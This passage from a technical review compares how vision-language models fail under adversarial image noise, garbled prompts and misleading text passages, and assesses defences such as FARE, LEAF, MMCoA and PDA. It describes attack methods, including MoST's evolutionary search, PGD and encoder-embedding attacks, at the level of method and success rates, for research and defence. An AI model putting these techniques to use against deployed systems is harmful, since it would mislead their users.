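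Because one word is a small share of a long prompt, newer tests often set the text budget as a share of the whole text. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) does this with 1,000 questions of more than 20 words from MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures. Character, word and sentence edits each changed GPT-4o's responses by more than 30%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses changed least. The study also found that larger models, and those better at following instructions, changed their responses more because they detected the errors in the prompt. But a changed response isn't necessarily wrong, so a model that mentions a typing error and then answers correctly may look vulnerable.

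The scoring rule also matters more when answers are free text. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) accepts a reply to a VQAv2 question if it contains any annotator's answer or is contained in one. Taken literally, this rule accepts "I do not know" when the right answer is "no", because "not" contains the letters "no". Such a lenient rule can hide successful attacks, whereas the strict rule of Yin and colleagues counts harmless changes as successful attacks.

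### MoST: searching for failures through either input

MoST, the testing method of Weissl and colleagues, needs only query access. It combines twelve kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, with eight kinds of prompt change, such as broken words, synonyms, similar-sounding words and a garbled opening. Each change has an adjustable strength, and the strengths across both inputs can total at most 1. An evolutionary search starts with 50 combinations and varies the best ones for up to 100 rounds. It is designed to reduce the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones while keeping the image and the meaning of the prompt close to the originals.

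Weissl and colleagues ran the search separately for image-only, text-only and joint perturbation on Qwen3-VL-4B, Kimi-VL-A3B, InternVL3.5-8B and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B. The images were driving scenes and ImageNet photographs, which showed one object, several objects of one kind or objects of several kinds. They tested each model only on images where its bounding boxes initially overlapped the correct ones by at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Under the strictest rule, an attack succeeded if it cut the overlap below 0.25.

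For Qwen3-VL, 95 of the 100 single-object photographs qualified. The failure rates on them depend on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the wrong place | 4.2% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| Wrong boxes or no boxes | 5.3% | 93.7% | 89.5% |
| Wrong boxes, no boxes or unreadable output | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |

Text is clearly the weaker input here. The image-only search made many attempts, using an average of 4,489 of the 5,050 permitted model runs. But the text-only rate more than doubles when empty answers count as failures, and some of those answers may be reasonable. MoST can turn "elephant" into "ella font", and a model that answers that there is no "ella font" in the photograph has arguably followed its instructions. In the human check of the Qwen3-VL examples, participants rejected 21.6% because the prompt was unclear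 and 11.5% because the image was unclear. Unclear prompts therefore probably inflate the text-only rate, but they are too rare to explain the whole gap.

The other models are less one-sided. The table shows their results on single-object photographs under the most lenient rule, which also counts empty and unreadable output.

| Model | Photographs tested | Image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
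| Qwen3-VL | 95 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Nemotron 3 | 96 | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 32 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 52 | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Weissl and colleagues used paired tests to compare success rates on the same images. Joint and text-only perturbation were significantly more effective than image-only perturbation for Qwen3-VL on all three kinds of ImageNet photograph, and for Nemotron on single objects when empty answers were counted. Image-only perturbation was never significantly the most effective. The three types of perturbation did not differ significantly for InternVL or Kimi.

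InternVL3.5 takes its language model from the Qwen3 series and uses the same text tokenizer as Qwen3-VL, yet ordinary image damage makes it fail far more often than Qwen3-VL, so the language model alone can't explain which input is weaker. The cause may be a difference in how the two models connect images to language or in how much localization training they had, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

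Several results rest on few images. Kimi failed on 48% to 87% of the unaltered images, depending on the type of scene, and InternVL failed on 48% to 89%. The rates for driving scenes are consistent with 56 images, not the stated 100. Only six of these qualified for InternVL, so its 100% text-only failure rate on driving scenes represents six failures out of six.

Most of Kimi's failures are formatting errors. On photographs with several kinds of object, joint perturbation made it misplace the boxes in 16% of cases, but counting unreadable output as failure raises the rate to 92%. A program that reads the boxes automatically would fail in all these cases, but unreadable output is poor evidence of whether the model misunderstood the picture.

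### A score for damage and visibility

A joint attack can look better than a text-only attack because it does more damage or because its changes are harder to notice. Weissl and colleagues combine both in a score called Stealth-Weighted Task Degradation (SWTD). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{SWTD} = \frac{T_0 - T_M}{T_0} \times \left(1 - \text{average visibility of the changes}\right)$$

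where *T*₀ and *T*<sub>M</sub> are the overlap with the correct boxes before and after the attack. The visibility of an image change is one minus a standard measure of structural similarity. The visibility of a text change is the edit distance, which is the number of character edits relative to the length of the text. The average covers only the inputs that the attack changed.

Averaging visibility across the two inputs favours joint attacks. Suppose a prompt change with a visibility of 0.2 cuts the overlap from 0.8 to 0.2. The damage is 0.75 and the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. If the attacker adds a faint image change with a visibility of 0.05 that has no effect on the model, the average visibility falls to 0.125 and the score rises to 0.66, even though the attack is no more effective.

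For Qwen3-VL on single-object photographs, the published average scores are 0.26 for image-only, 0.60 for text-only and 0.81 for joint perturbation. Dividing out the average visibility suggests that text-only and joint perturbation did about the same damage, 0.93 and 0.94. If the score counted only the visibility of the text change, joint perturbation would score about 0.73, so roughly 0.08 of its 0.21 lead over text-only perturbation comes from averaging in a less visible image change.

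The smaller text edits are stronger evidence that joint perturbation has an advantage. Joint search needed significantly smaller text edits than text-only search in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene type. For Qwen3-VL on single objects, the average edit distance was 0.224 with joint search and 0.352 with text-only search. Some of this reduction may come from the search procedure, which starts by dividing its budget between the two inputs and so begins with weaker text changes. Even with smaller edits, the joint attacks usually succeeded about as often as the text-only ones.

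### Gradient attacks on the image

MoST's results might suggest that images are no longer a serious weakness, at least in Qwen3-VL. Gradient-based attacks give mixed evidence. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) notes that white-box image attacks have been less successful on question answering than on image classification, and the results of Fox and colleagues fit this. They measured the accuracy of two generative models on 500 VQAv2 questions under PGD attack.

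| Pixel budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

A loss of 10.6 points at 16/255 is small compared with the 25% to 65% success rates that Yin and colleagues reached on older models with the same pixel budget. But this attack was probably far from the strongest possible. It took only five steps at 2/255 and thirty at the largest budget. Llama's accuracy is also higher at 16/255 and 128/255 than at 8/255, which could not happen if the attack always found the most harmful change. LLaVA still scores 51.4% at 255/255, a budget that allows any picture. Some of those correct answers probably come from guessing and the lenient scoring rule.

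Llama's smaller losses also do not show that it is more robust, because it has less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy without an attack is 42.8%, whereas Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their setup, such as the prompt format.

The damage also depends on what the attack tries to change. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes an attack that targets unusually large values inside the network, with a budget of 1/255. VQAv2 accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 73.9% to 70.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but rose from 75.1% to 75.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Because the budget is tiny and the attack was not aimed at the answer, these small changes are weak evidence that the models would resist an attack aimed at the answer.

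Attacks on the image encoder can do much more. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses gradients from the encoder alone, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the models tested. The attack pushes the image's embedding away from that of the original, much as Zhang and colleagues did for retrieval. Because the distance is zero at the start and gives no useful gradient, it first adds a little random noise to the image.

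Zini and colleagues then prompted the model for a one-sentence description and used a separate language model to check whether it still matched the description of the original photograph. At a budget of about 13/255, the descriptions no longer matched for 93.7% of images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93.0% with Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 99% with Granite-Vision and FastVLM. It was much harder to make the model describe one randomly chosen photograph as if it were another, with success ranging from 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% for Granite-Vision.

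The high rates apply to descriptions, which may change more easily than short answers. If noise makes a model describe a dog on a beach as a cat on a beach, the description no longer matches, but the answer to "Is this a beach?" is still right. Comparing 93.7% with the accuracy losses in question answering therefore mixes the effects of the attack and the task.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares attack methods more closely, on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. In its examples, older image attacks often leave the main content of the model's reply correct or introduce only small errors. The new attack uses patterns in the model's intermediate layers. With the same perturbation budget, it more often makes the model name the wrong objects or describe an unrelated scene, so a model that resists one image attack may still be vulnerable to another.

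Some image attacks also work without access to the target model's internals. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tests LVR, a model that does part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. The attacker sees only the answer probabilities and repeatedly makes small changes to the image that help the attack. This cuts accuracy on MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, from 70.7% to 57.3% after 50 queries and to 49.3% after 300. White-box attacks reduce accuracy further.

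*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that take several images at once. It computes two universal noise patterns on one model, Mantis-CLIP, and adds them to two of the images in each example, with a budget of 12/255. The noise makes the model attend more to the altered images when it processes the others, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every image. The success rate averages 75.8% over seven models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks.

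That average probably overstates the damage. Ishmam and colleagues define success as the share of altered examples that get a wrong answer, and do not say whether they exclude examples the model got wrong before the attack. On a hard benchmark, many of the "successes" could be mistakes the model would have made anyway. The gain over earlier attacks is more informative, because those mistakes would count equally for both methods.

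### How both results can be true

MoST can change an image more than a gradient attack does and still do less harm. Its search can stop at a root-mean-square pixel difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. An attack at 16/255 can move each pixel value by at most 16 levels. But MoST's search controls only the strengths of twelve kinds of damage, while PGD can adjust every pixel value separately.

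In the toy model from the discussion of reliance, shifting every pixel value by 2/255 in the most harmful direction lowered the score by about 3.5. Random shifts of 0.1 are nearly thirteen times as large but would typically change the score by only about 0.07. Blur and fog are not random like this and can remove details the model needs, but unlike PGD noise, they are not fitted to a particular model's weights.

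Text search works almost as well without gradients, so MoST compares a fairly effective text search with image damage that is much weaker than the worst case. Image attacks were similarly handicapped when Lu and colleagues transferred retrieval attacks between models with a small pixel budget, which made text the weaker input.

The results of Weissl and colleagues and of Zini and colleagues are therefore compatible. One set suggests that Qwen3-VL handles blurred or foggy pictures well but garbled prompts badly. The other shows that a closely related model, Qwen2.5-VL, can fail on almost any picture if the attacker knows its encoder. Neither shows which input would be weaker against an attacker with full access to both. A direct test would use the same photographs to test Qwen3-VL with MoST's prompt search and with a PGD attack on the model's boxes.

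Prompts may also be a greater weakness in localization than in question answering. In MoST, only the object's name tells the model what to find, and the answer must follow an exact format. A question such as "What colour is the dog?" is often still clear with a typing error, and nearly any form of the right answer is accepted. MoST includes none of the three tasks at the centre of the common summary, so its results can't directly confirm or refute that summary.

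### When the text contradicts the picture

Prompts often include text besides the instruction, such as a caption, a document or the code of a web page, and this text can suggest a wrong answer. The language priors that misled earlier question-answering models came from the training data rather than the input.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested how ten models handle such conflicts. For each question about an image, GPT-4o wrote one passage that supports the right answer and another that supports a wrong one. A sentence in the prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors. Deng and colleagues first recorded the model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone. Where the two differed, they checked which one the model gave when it had both, and calculated a text preference ratio:

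$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{answers that match the text}}{\text{answers that match the text} + \text{answers that match the image}}$$

The table shows some of their results for VQAv2.

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a misleading passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
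| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", but it varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet mostly followed the image and lost no accuracy. Qwen2-VL lost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o only 8, even though their ratios are similar. The ratio omits answers that match neither source, so the gap may arise because Qwen2-VL often gave a third answer, or the right answer in different words.

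The preference also varies with the task. GPT-4o mini followed the misleading text in 52% of conflicts on VQAv2 and 80% on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures. When it had to identify a company from a web page's screenshot and misleading code, it followed the code in only 7% of cases. All ten models are now old, so these figures don't describe the systems people use today.

Models can also rely too much on the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) also tested whether models could report what a caption says when the picture contradicts it. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported what the picture showed instead. When asked about the picture, LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the datasets. A study that asks only about the picture cannot detect over-reliance on images.

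Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for these differences. A model might follow the text because the passage gives stronger evidence or because the model gives more weight to text in general. To separate the two, they measured how strongly each model preferred the text's answer to the image's answer in four situations: with the question alone, with the text added, with the image added and with both. They then fitted

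$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here *s* is the model's preference, in log-odds, when it has both sources, and a positive value favours the text's answer. The starting preference from the question alone is π₀. The evidence terms *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> measure how far the text alone and the image alone move that preference, and the weights β are the same for every example in a dataset.

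Suppose a passage calls the sky grey, which gives evidence of +4, and a photograph shows a blue sky, which gives evidence of −2. The model weights the text by 0.6 and the image by 1.0, and has no starting preference. The result is 0.6 × 4 − 1.0 × 2 = +0.4, so the model answers "grey" although it gives more weight to the image. If someone replaces a few words in the passage and its evidence drops to +3, the result is −0.2 and the model answers "blue".

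Barua and colleagues tested this on 2,765 examples and four models with 3 to about 10 billion parameters, blurring the images and replacing random words in the passages. They fitted the weights on examples with at most one damaged input, then predicted the models' preferences when both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for two Qwen models and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule of following the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%.

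On pictures of documents, whose small print is easily lost, a slight blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from following the image to following the text. The shift was more gradual on everyday photographs. Which source a model follows can therefore depend on how much information a given type of damage removes from a given type of picture.

These results also bear on whether damaging both inputs has a greater effect than the sum of damaging each one alone. Barua and colleagues found that adding a term for interaction between the text and the image barely improved the predictions, so the two sources of evidence are additive on this scale. But the study used ordinary damage, which leaves open whether an attacker can create an interaction by fitting the image noise to the words.

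A model that follows a false passage is not necessarily sensitive to small changes in the text. Deng and colleagues used complete, coherent false statements, a much larger change than replacing one word. Their results show how much a model relies on text that someone else has supplied, while MoST shows how well it performs when its instructions are damaged.

### Whether an attacked image fails every question

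Attack studies on VQAv2 usually compute the noise for one question and score the model on the same question. In use, the attacker may not know what people will ask about a picture. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives early evidence that this difference matters. Its attack targets the main object in the picture, using a label such as "a photo of a dog". LLaVA's general descriptions of two attacked images were completely wrong, but it still answered most questions about other parts of them correctly.

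One would expect this if the noise changes only some of the information in the image's embedding. Noise that makes a dog look like a cat needn't affect the colour of the sofa or the number of people in the room. A success rate measured with questions about the attacked object therefore overstates the effect on questions in general. *V-Attack* (2025) measures success this way, using three questions per picture that GPT-4o wrote about the attacked object. This is a fair test of whether the attack changes the object as intended, but it doesn't measure how many other questions would fail.

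An attacker can reduce this dependence on the question. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) computes image noise meant to cause wrong answers to questions the attacker doesn't know. The paper reports that this noise works about as well as attacks on known questions. On unknown questions, it reportedly works much better than noise computed for one specific question.

Attacks on the encoder may carry over to other questions for a simpler reason. If noise moves the whole embedding far from the original, as in Zini and colleagues' attack, the model has to answer every question from the same damaged representation. They tested only descriptions, so it is unknown how many specific questions the model would still answer correctly.

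*Mind the Spike* tests two prompts on the same attacked images. It computes the noise using the VQAv2 question, then prompts the model with both that question and a request for a caption. For Qwen3-VL-8B, question-answering accuracy fell by 4% of its original value, and CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, fell by 8%. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the drops were 3% and 14%. The damage was small, but it extended to the captioning prompt, which was not used to compute the noise.

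## How defending one input affects the other

Training a model to withstand image noise may leave the text as the easier input to attack, either because the defence made the text side more fragile or because only the image side improved. To tell these apart, researchers have to attack the undefended input both before and after the defence. Few researchers do this, and most published defences protect only the image.

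### Training the image encoder

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer computes noise that fools the current model, then adjusts the model to handle the noisy images correctly. With CLIP, plain adversarial training on a fixed set of labels breaks the match between images and text that makes the model useful for new tasks. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes how text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) deals with this. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the image encoder to keep a noisy image closest to the right caption:

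$$\min_{f_I} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(f_T(t_{y_i}) \cdot f_I(v_i + \delta_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(f_T(t_j) \cdot f_I(v_i + \delta_i)\big)}$$

Here *f*<sub>I</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> are the image and text encoders, δ<sub>i</sub> is the noise on image *v*<sub>i</sub>, *t*<sub>j</sub> is the caption for label *j*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct label. The text encoder stays fixed, while the image embeddings can change freely as long as the correct caption scores highest.

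FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels or text. It trains the image encoder to give a noisy image the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one:

$$\min_{f_I} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f_I(v_i + \delta_i) - f_I^{\text{orig}}(v_i) \rVert^2$$

This matters for systems such as LLaVA, whose other parts are built to work with CLIP's original embeddings. When both are trained with a budget of 2/255, TeCoA moves the embeddings of clean ImageNet photographs by an average squared distance of 237, and FARE by 33. FARE is trained on almost exactly this measure, so its better result is expected. Performance in a complete system is a better test. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder and attacked the images with PGD at 2/255. The caption score measures similarity to human descriptions.

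| Image encoder | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, attacked | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 86.2% | 44.5% | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 0.835 | 0.806 |

FARE reduces the drop in question-answering accuracy under attack from about 42 points to 12.5, but it lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by more than twice as much and still leaves the model slightly less accurate under attack than FARE does.

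Later methods mostly combine these two ideas. PMG-AFT keeps the model's predicted label probabilities close to those of the original CLIP, and AdvFLYP trains on image-text pairs from the web while preserving both embeddings and predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to set a separate constraint on each image's drift. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces TGA-ZSR, which guides the model's attention, and reports about 24% higher robust accuracy than FARE but 3.4% lower clean accuracy. That result comes from training on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are only 64 × 64 pixels, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the same settings do worse when training on ImageNet.

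All of these methods use text only as a fixed reference for the images, or don't use it at all. An attacker who alters the text therefore faces much the same text encoder as before.

### Training on altered text

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's objective to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, changes one character in a sentence and trains the encoder to give the changed sentence the same embedding as the original. To find a harmful change quickly, LEAF tries a blank at each of 50 random positions separately, keeps the position that moves the embedding most, then tries 50 random characters there.

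LEAF trains on character edits rather than word substitutions because substitutions so often change the meaning. It cites Hou and colleagues, who found that 56.5% of their own word attacks changed the meaning. LEAF also rejects any edit that creates a new English word, as when "cat" becomes "car". Without that rule, training on the altered text lowered clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%, from 74.7% with FARE alone. If the text encoder learns to ignore the difference between "cat" and "car", it can no longer help to tell photographs of them apart. A badly designed text defence can therefore damage performance even on unattacked images.

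Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every combination of ordinary and robust encoders. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP-ViT-L/14 when classifying ImageNet photographs with noise of up to 2/255, and when sorting AG-News items by topic with one character changed.

| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, image attack | AG-News, clean | AG-News, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
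| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the image and text encoders separately for robustness. Accuracy under text attack barely changed when the image encoder was made robust, and a robust text encoder gave no protection against image noise. Two larger models showed the same pattern, except that in one of them accuracy under text attack fell by about three points with the robust image encoder. The experiments did not include attacks that perturb both inputs together.

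The text defence also helps retrieval. One test changed characters in 1,000 text queries to MSCOCO to steer each query towards an unrelated sentence. Two changes per query cut R@1 from 49.1% to 30.7% with ordinary encoders, but only from 48.7% to 40.2% when both encoders were robust. In the largest retrieval model tested, the protection lowers clean R@1 by more, from 60.6% to 56.0%. These tests used unaltered photographs, so the results don't show how well the protected system would work with a tampered gallery.

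For question answering, the closest equivalent is Shah and colleagues' consistency training, which barely improved accuracy on rephrased questions. Their test set changes only the question.

### Training on both inputs

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, offer the clearest test of whether the weakness moves. Their method, MMCoA, adds two losses together. One matches noisy images to clean captions, much as TeCoA does, and the other matches altered captions to clean images. They also trained with each loss alone and attacked the image, the text and both. The task is image classification with CLIP, with noise of up to 1/255 and one word replaced in the caption for a label. These are their ImageNet results:

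| Training against | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Image noise | 53.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Word changes | 51.5% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 8.0% |
| Both | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

The image is the weaker input in the original CLIP, but training against image noise makes it more robust than the text. The text does not become more fragile. The text attack removes 77% of the original model's clean accuracy and 75% of the retrained model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, it removes 67% for both models. After the retraining, an attacker who can choose either input does more damage by attacking the text, but still less than image noise did to the original model.

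Joint training protects both inputs, but it protects text less well than text training alone. Adding the text loss to image training raises accuracy under image attack from 32.6% to 46.6%. Adding the image loss to text training lowers accuracy under text attack from 50.8% to 41.3%, and this accuracy also falls on the other three datasets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that matching noisy images to clean text weakens the text defence. Another possible explanation is that joint training gives each loss half the weight, so the text loss counts for less than it does in text training alone. The benefit to images is also smaller than it looks, because TeCoA, which they tuned separately, reaches 41.5% under image attack without text training.

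The design of the text attack limits what can be concluded from these figures. The attack usually replaces the label name, so "a photo of a dog" might become "a photo of a horse". A model that learns to match the new caption to pictures of dogs may only have memorised the substitution, which would explain why the protection doesn't carry over to new labels. When Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, no method clearly improved on CLIP under text attack. Under joint attack, average accuracy on the 14 unseen datasets is 21.9% for MMCoA and 20.5% for TeCoA, so training on text adds very little. Average clean accuracy, with ImageNet included, drops from 63% to about 54% for both.

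In retrieval, too, image training accounts for most of the gain. Under Co-Attack on MSCOCO at 2/255, image-to-text R@1 is 3.9% for CLIP, 10.9% for TeCoA and 13.2% for MMCoA. Text-to-image R@1 is 1.7%, 7.4% and 7.4%, respectively. Even the defended scores are very low, perhaps because both defences were trained on labels rather than real captions.

In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda and colleagues (2024) alter both images and texts during training. They also use the fact that one photograph can have several captions and one caption can fit several photographs. A defence that trains on a single caption per image prepares the model only for noise that pushes the image away from that caption.

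### One encoder retrained, the other frozen

A 2025 NeurIPS workshop study, *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, tests the question even more directly by retraining one of CLIP's encoders on altered inputs while keeping the other frozen. The model must decide whether memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, each a picture with a caption, are hateful. This is not one of the three tasks in this report, but it resembles visual entailment because the label can depend on how the picture and words relate. The study does not report the number of test memes or the perturbation budget. It measures F1, a score up to 100 that falls when the model misses hateful memes or flags harmless ones.

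| Retrained encoder | Image | Text | F1, one-step attack | F1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | Clean | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| None | Altered | Clean | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| None | Clean | Altered | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| None | Altered | Altered | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Image | Altered | Clean | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| Image | Altered | Altered | 62.1 | 71.8 |
| Text | Clean | Altered | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Text | Altered | Altered | 64.1 | 70.8 |
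| Both | Altered | Altered | 69.9 | 71.4 |

Text attacks lower F1 slightly more than image attacks do, by 0.45 points in one column and 0.05 in the other, so the results don't support the study's conclusion that the image is consistently the weaker side. Differences this small could be due to a handful of memes. With both encoders retrained, F1 reaches only 71.4 under PGD, slightly less than with the image encoder retrained alone, so the recovery is not complete, contrary to the study's claim.

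In the one-step column, adding the text attack to the image attack lowers the score by a further 1.4 points before the image encoder is retrained to resist noise, and by a further 8 points afterward. Retraining did not make the text attack stronger, since on its own it lowered the original model's score by more than 11 points. Its effect was hidden before retraining because the image attack had already done most of the damage. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found.

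The PGD column doesn't fit this account. When only the image encoder is retrained, altering the text does not reduce performance, even though the text encoder is unchanged and was vulnerable to PGD before. The retrained model may have learned to depend less on the caption, or the text attack may not have adapted to the new image encoder. Without the perturbation budgets and a sample size, the table can't support a general claim in either direction.

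Rashid and Rivas ran similar attacks and retraining on CLIP in 2026, using Hateful Memes and a large dataset of suspicious car parts. They also conclude that image perturbations do the most damage. Both tasks are classification, so this is at best indirect evidence about question answering, entailment or retrieval.

### Fusion that discounts a corrupted source

Another approach changes how a model combines its inputs, so that one corrupted source can't determine the output. This works best when several sources carry the same information. If a car's camera, radar and laser scanner all track the same pedestrian, the model can learn to detect which one conflicts with the other two.

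A picture and a question don't describe the same facts, so a model that discounts the picture has only the question left and falls back on language priors. In entailment, disagreement between picture and caption is the evidence for the label "contradiction", so the model must not treat it as a sign of tampering. Mismatch is also normal in retrieval, where every search involves thousands of mismatched pairs. Robust fusion is a better fit for prompts that include a passage about the picture, since the passage and the picture describe the same facts.

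Protecting one input could make the model easier to mislead through the other. The additive formula that Barua and colleagues fitted multiplies each source's evidence by a weight and adds the results. If a false passage provides evidence of +2 with a weight of 0.6, and the picture provides −2 with a weight of 1.0, the total is −0.8 and the model follows the picture. A defence that halves the picture's weight to limit the effect of noise would raise the total to +0.2, and the model would follow the false passage. The separate encoders trained in the CLIP studies avoid this trade-off because changing one does not change the other. A fused model such as ALBEF might not, because the same layers process both inputs.

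### PDA: rewording the question to protect the image

PDA, the defence of Xu and colleagues, needs no training or access to the vision-language model's internals. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about single visible facts. The vision-language model answers all 15 using the attacked image. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and the final answer is the majority vote of the resulting five.

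PDA assumes that noise fitted to one question may not spoil the answers to others. On VQAv2, it raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under a 2/255 attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, compared with 70.3% for FARE. Clean accuracy rises slightly, from 86.2% to 87.1%. For the 13B model, accuracy under attack rises from 59.3% to 78.7%, and clean accuracy falls by less than a point. With noise of 8/255, the tested model still answers 72% of questions correctly with PDA, compared with 39% without it.

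Some of PDA's benefit has little to do with attacks. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic object pictures, PDA improves the 7B model's accuracy by 32 points under attack, but also by 13 points on clean images. The same may be true of the commercial models, which Xu and colleagues tested on adversarial images made using LLaVA. PDA raises GPT-5's accuracy on the VQAv2 images from 81% to 90%, but without a clean score for comparison, we can't tell how much of that gain is recovery from the attack.

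They also tested attackers who know the defence and compute noise that works on average over many rewordings, many ways of splitting the question, or both. Accuracy on VQAv2 falls from 75% to 72%, 70% and 74% respectively. The attack that accounts for both oddly does the least harm, which suggests that the search was far from finding the worst noise. The undefended model's results suggest the same, since its accuracy drops only from 45% to 39% when the pixel budget quadruples. A harder test would aim white-box noise at the image embedding, as Zini and colleagues did, because all 15 questions would then depend on the same damaged representation.

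In a test on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full method takes 15.5 seconds per example, compared with 4.5 without a defence. Versions that skip the splitting step take 5.5 to 10.5 seconds. Simple changes to the image are also competitive. Random augmentation alone brings VQAv2 accuracy to 70%, and combining it with PDA brings it to 80%. The tests with informed attackers cover PDA but not these image changes.

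PDA makes the answer depend more on the text. In Xu and colleagues' tests on attacked VQAv2 images, the accuracy of Ovis2, another vision-language model, was 88.0% with no defence, 89.8% when GPT-4.1 mini did the rewording and 61.2% when Llama-3.1-8B did it. Poor rewording can therefore do more harm than the image noise it is meant to counter. Xu and colleagues attack only images, so the effect of an altered question is unknown. A good language model might correct a typing error, but if an attacker has replaced "small" with "cute", all 15 questions may contain the mistake.

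### Matching the defence to the task

PDA works best where there is a specific question to reword. In captioning, it raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's score under attack only from 0.753 to 0.774, while FARE reaches 0.806. For question answering against image noise, PDA has the better published results, but it takes extra seconds and depends on a good rewording model. FARE is the alternative for a system that has to answer quickly.

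Retrieval leaves fewer options, because a system can't put 15 questions to every item in a gallery. Cleaning the inputs takes little compute, but its benefits are limited. *SoK* (2024) reports that the best defence against Co-Attack in image-to-text search, which combines JPEG compression of the images with the grammar and spelling checker LanguageTool, reaches only about 50% accuracy. Zhang, Suya and colleagues, who studied adversarial hubs, found that common image transformations such as blur, compression and flips also hurt ordinary searches, lowering clean R@1 on MSCOCO by 14.1% on average. They see a basic conflict, since a retrieval model must be sensitive to small differences between similar photographs, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. Normalising the scores across queries tends to improve clean results, but it stops only general hubs. The better choice is to train the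 encoder for whichever input outsiders can change, which is the text encoder if users' queries are the concern and the image encoder if the gallery collects pictures automatically.

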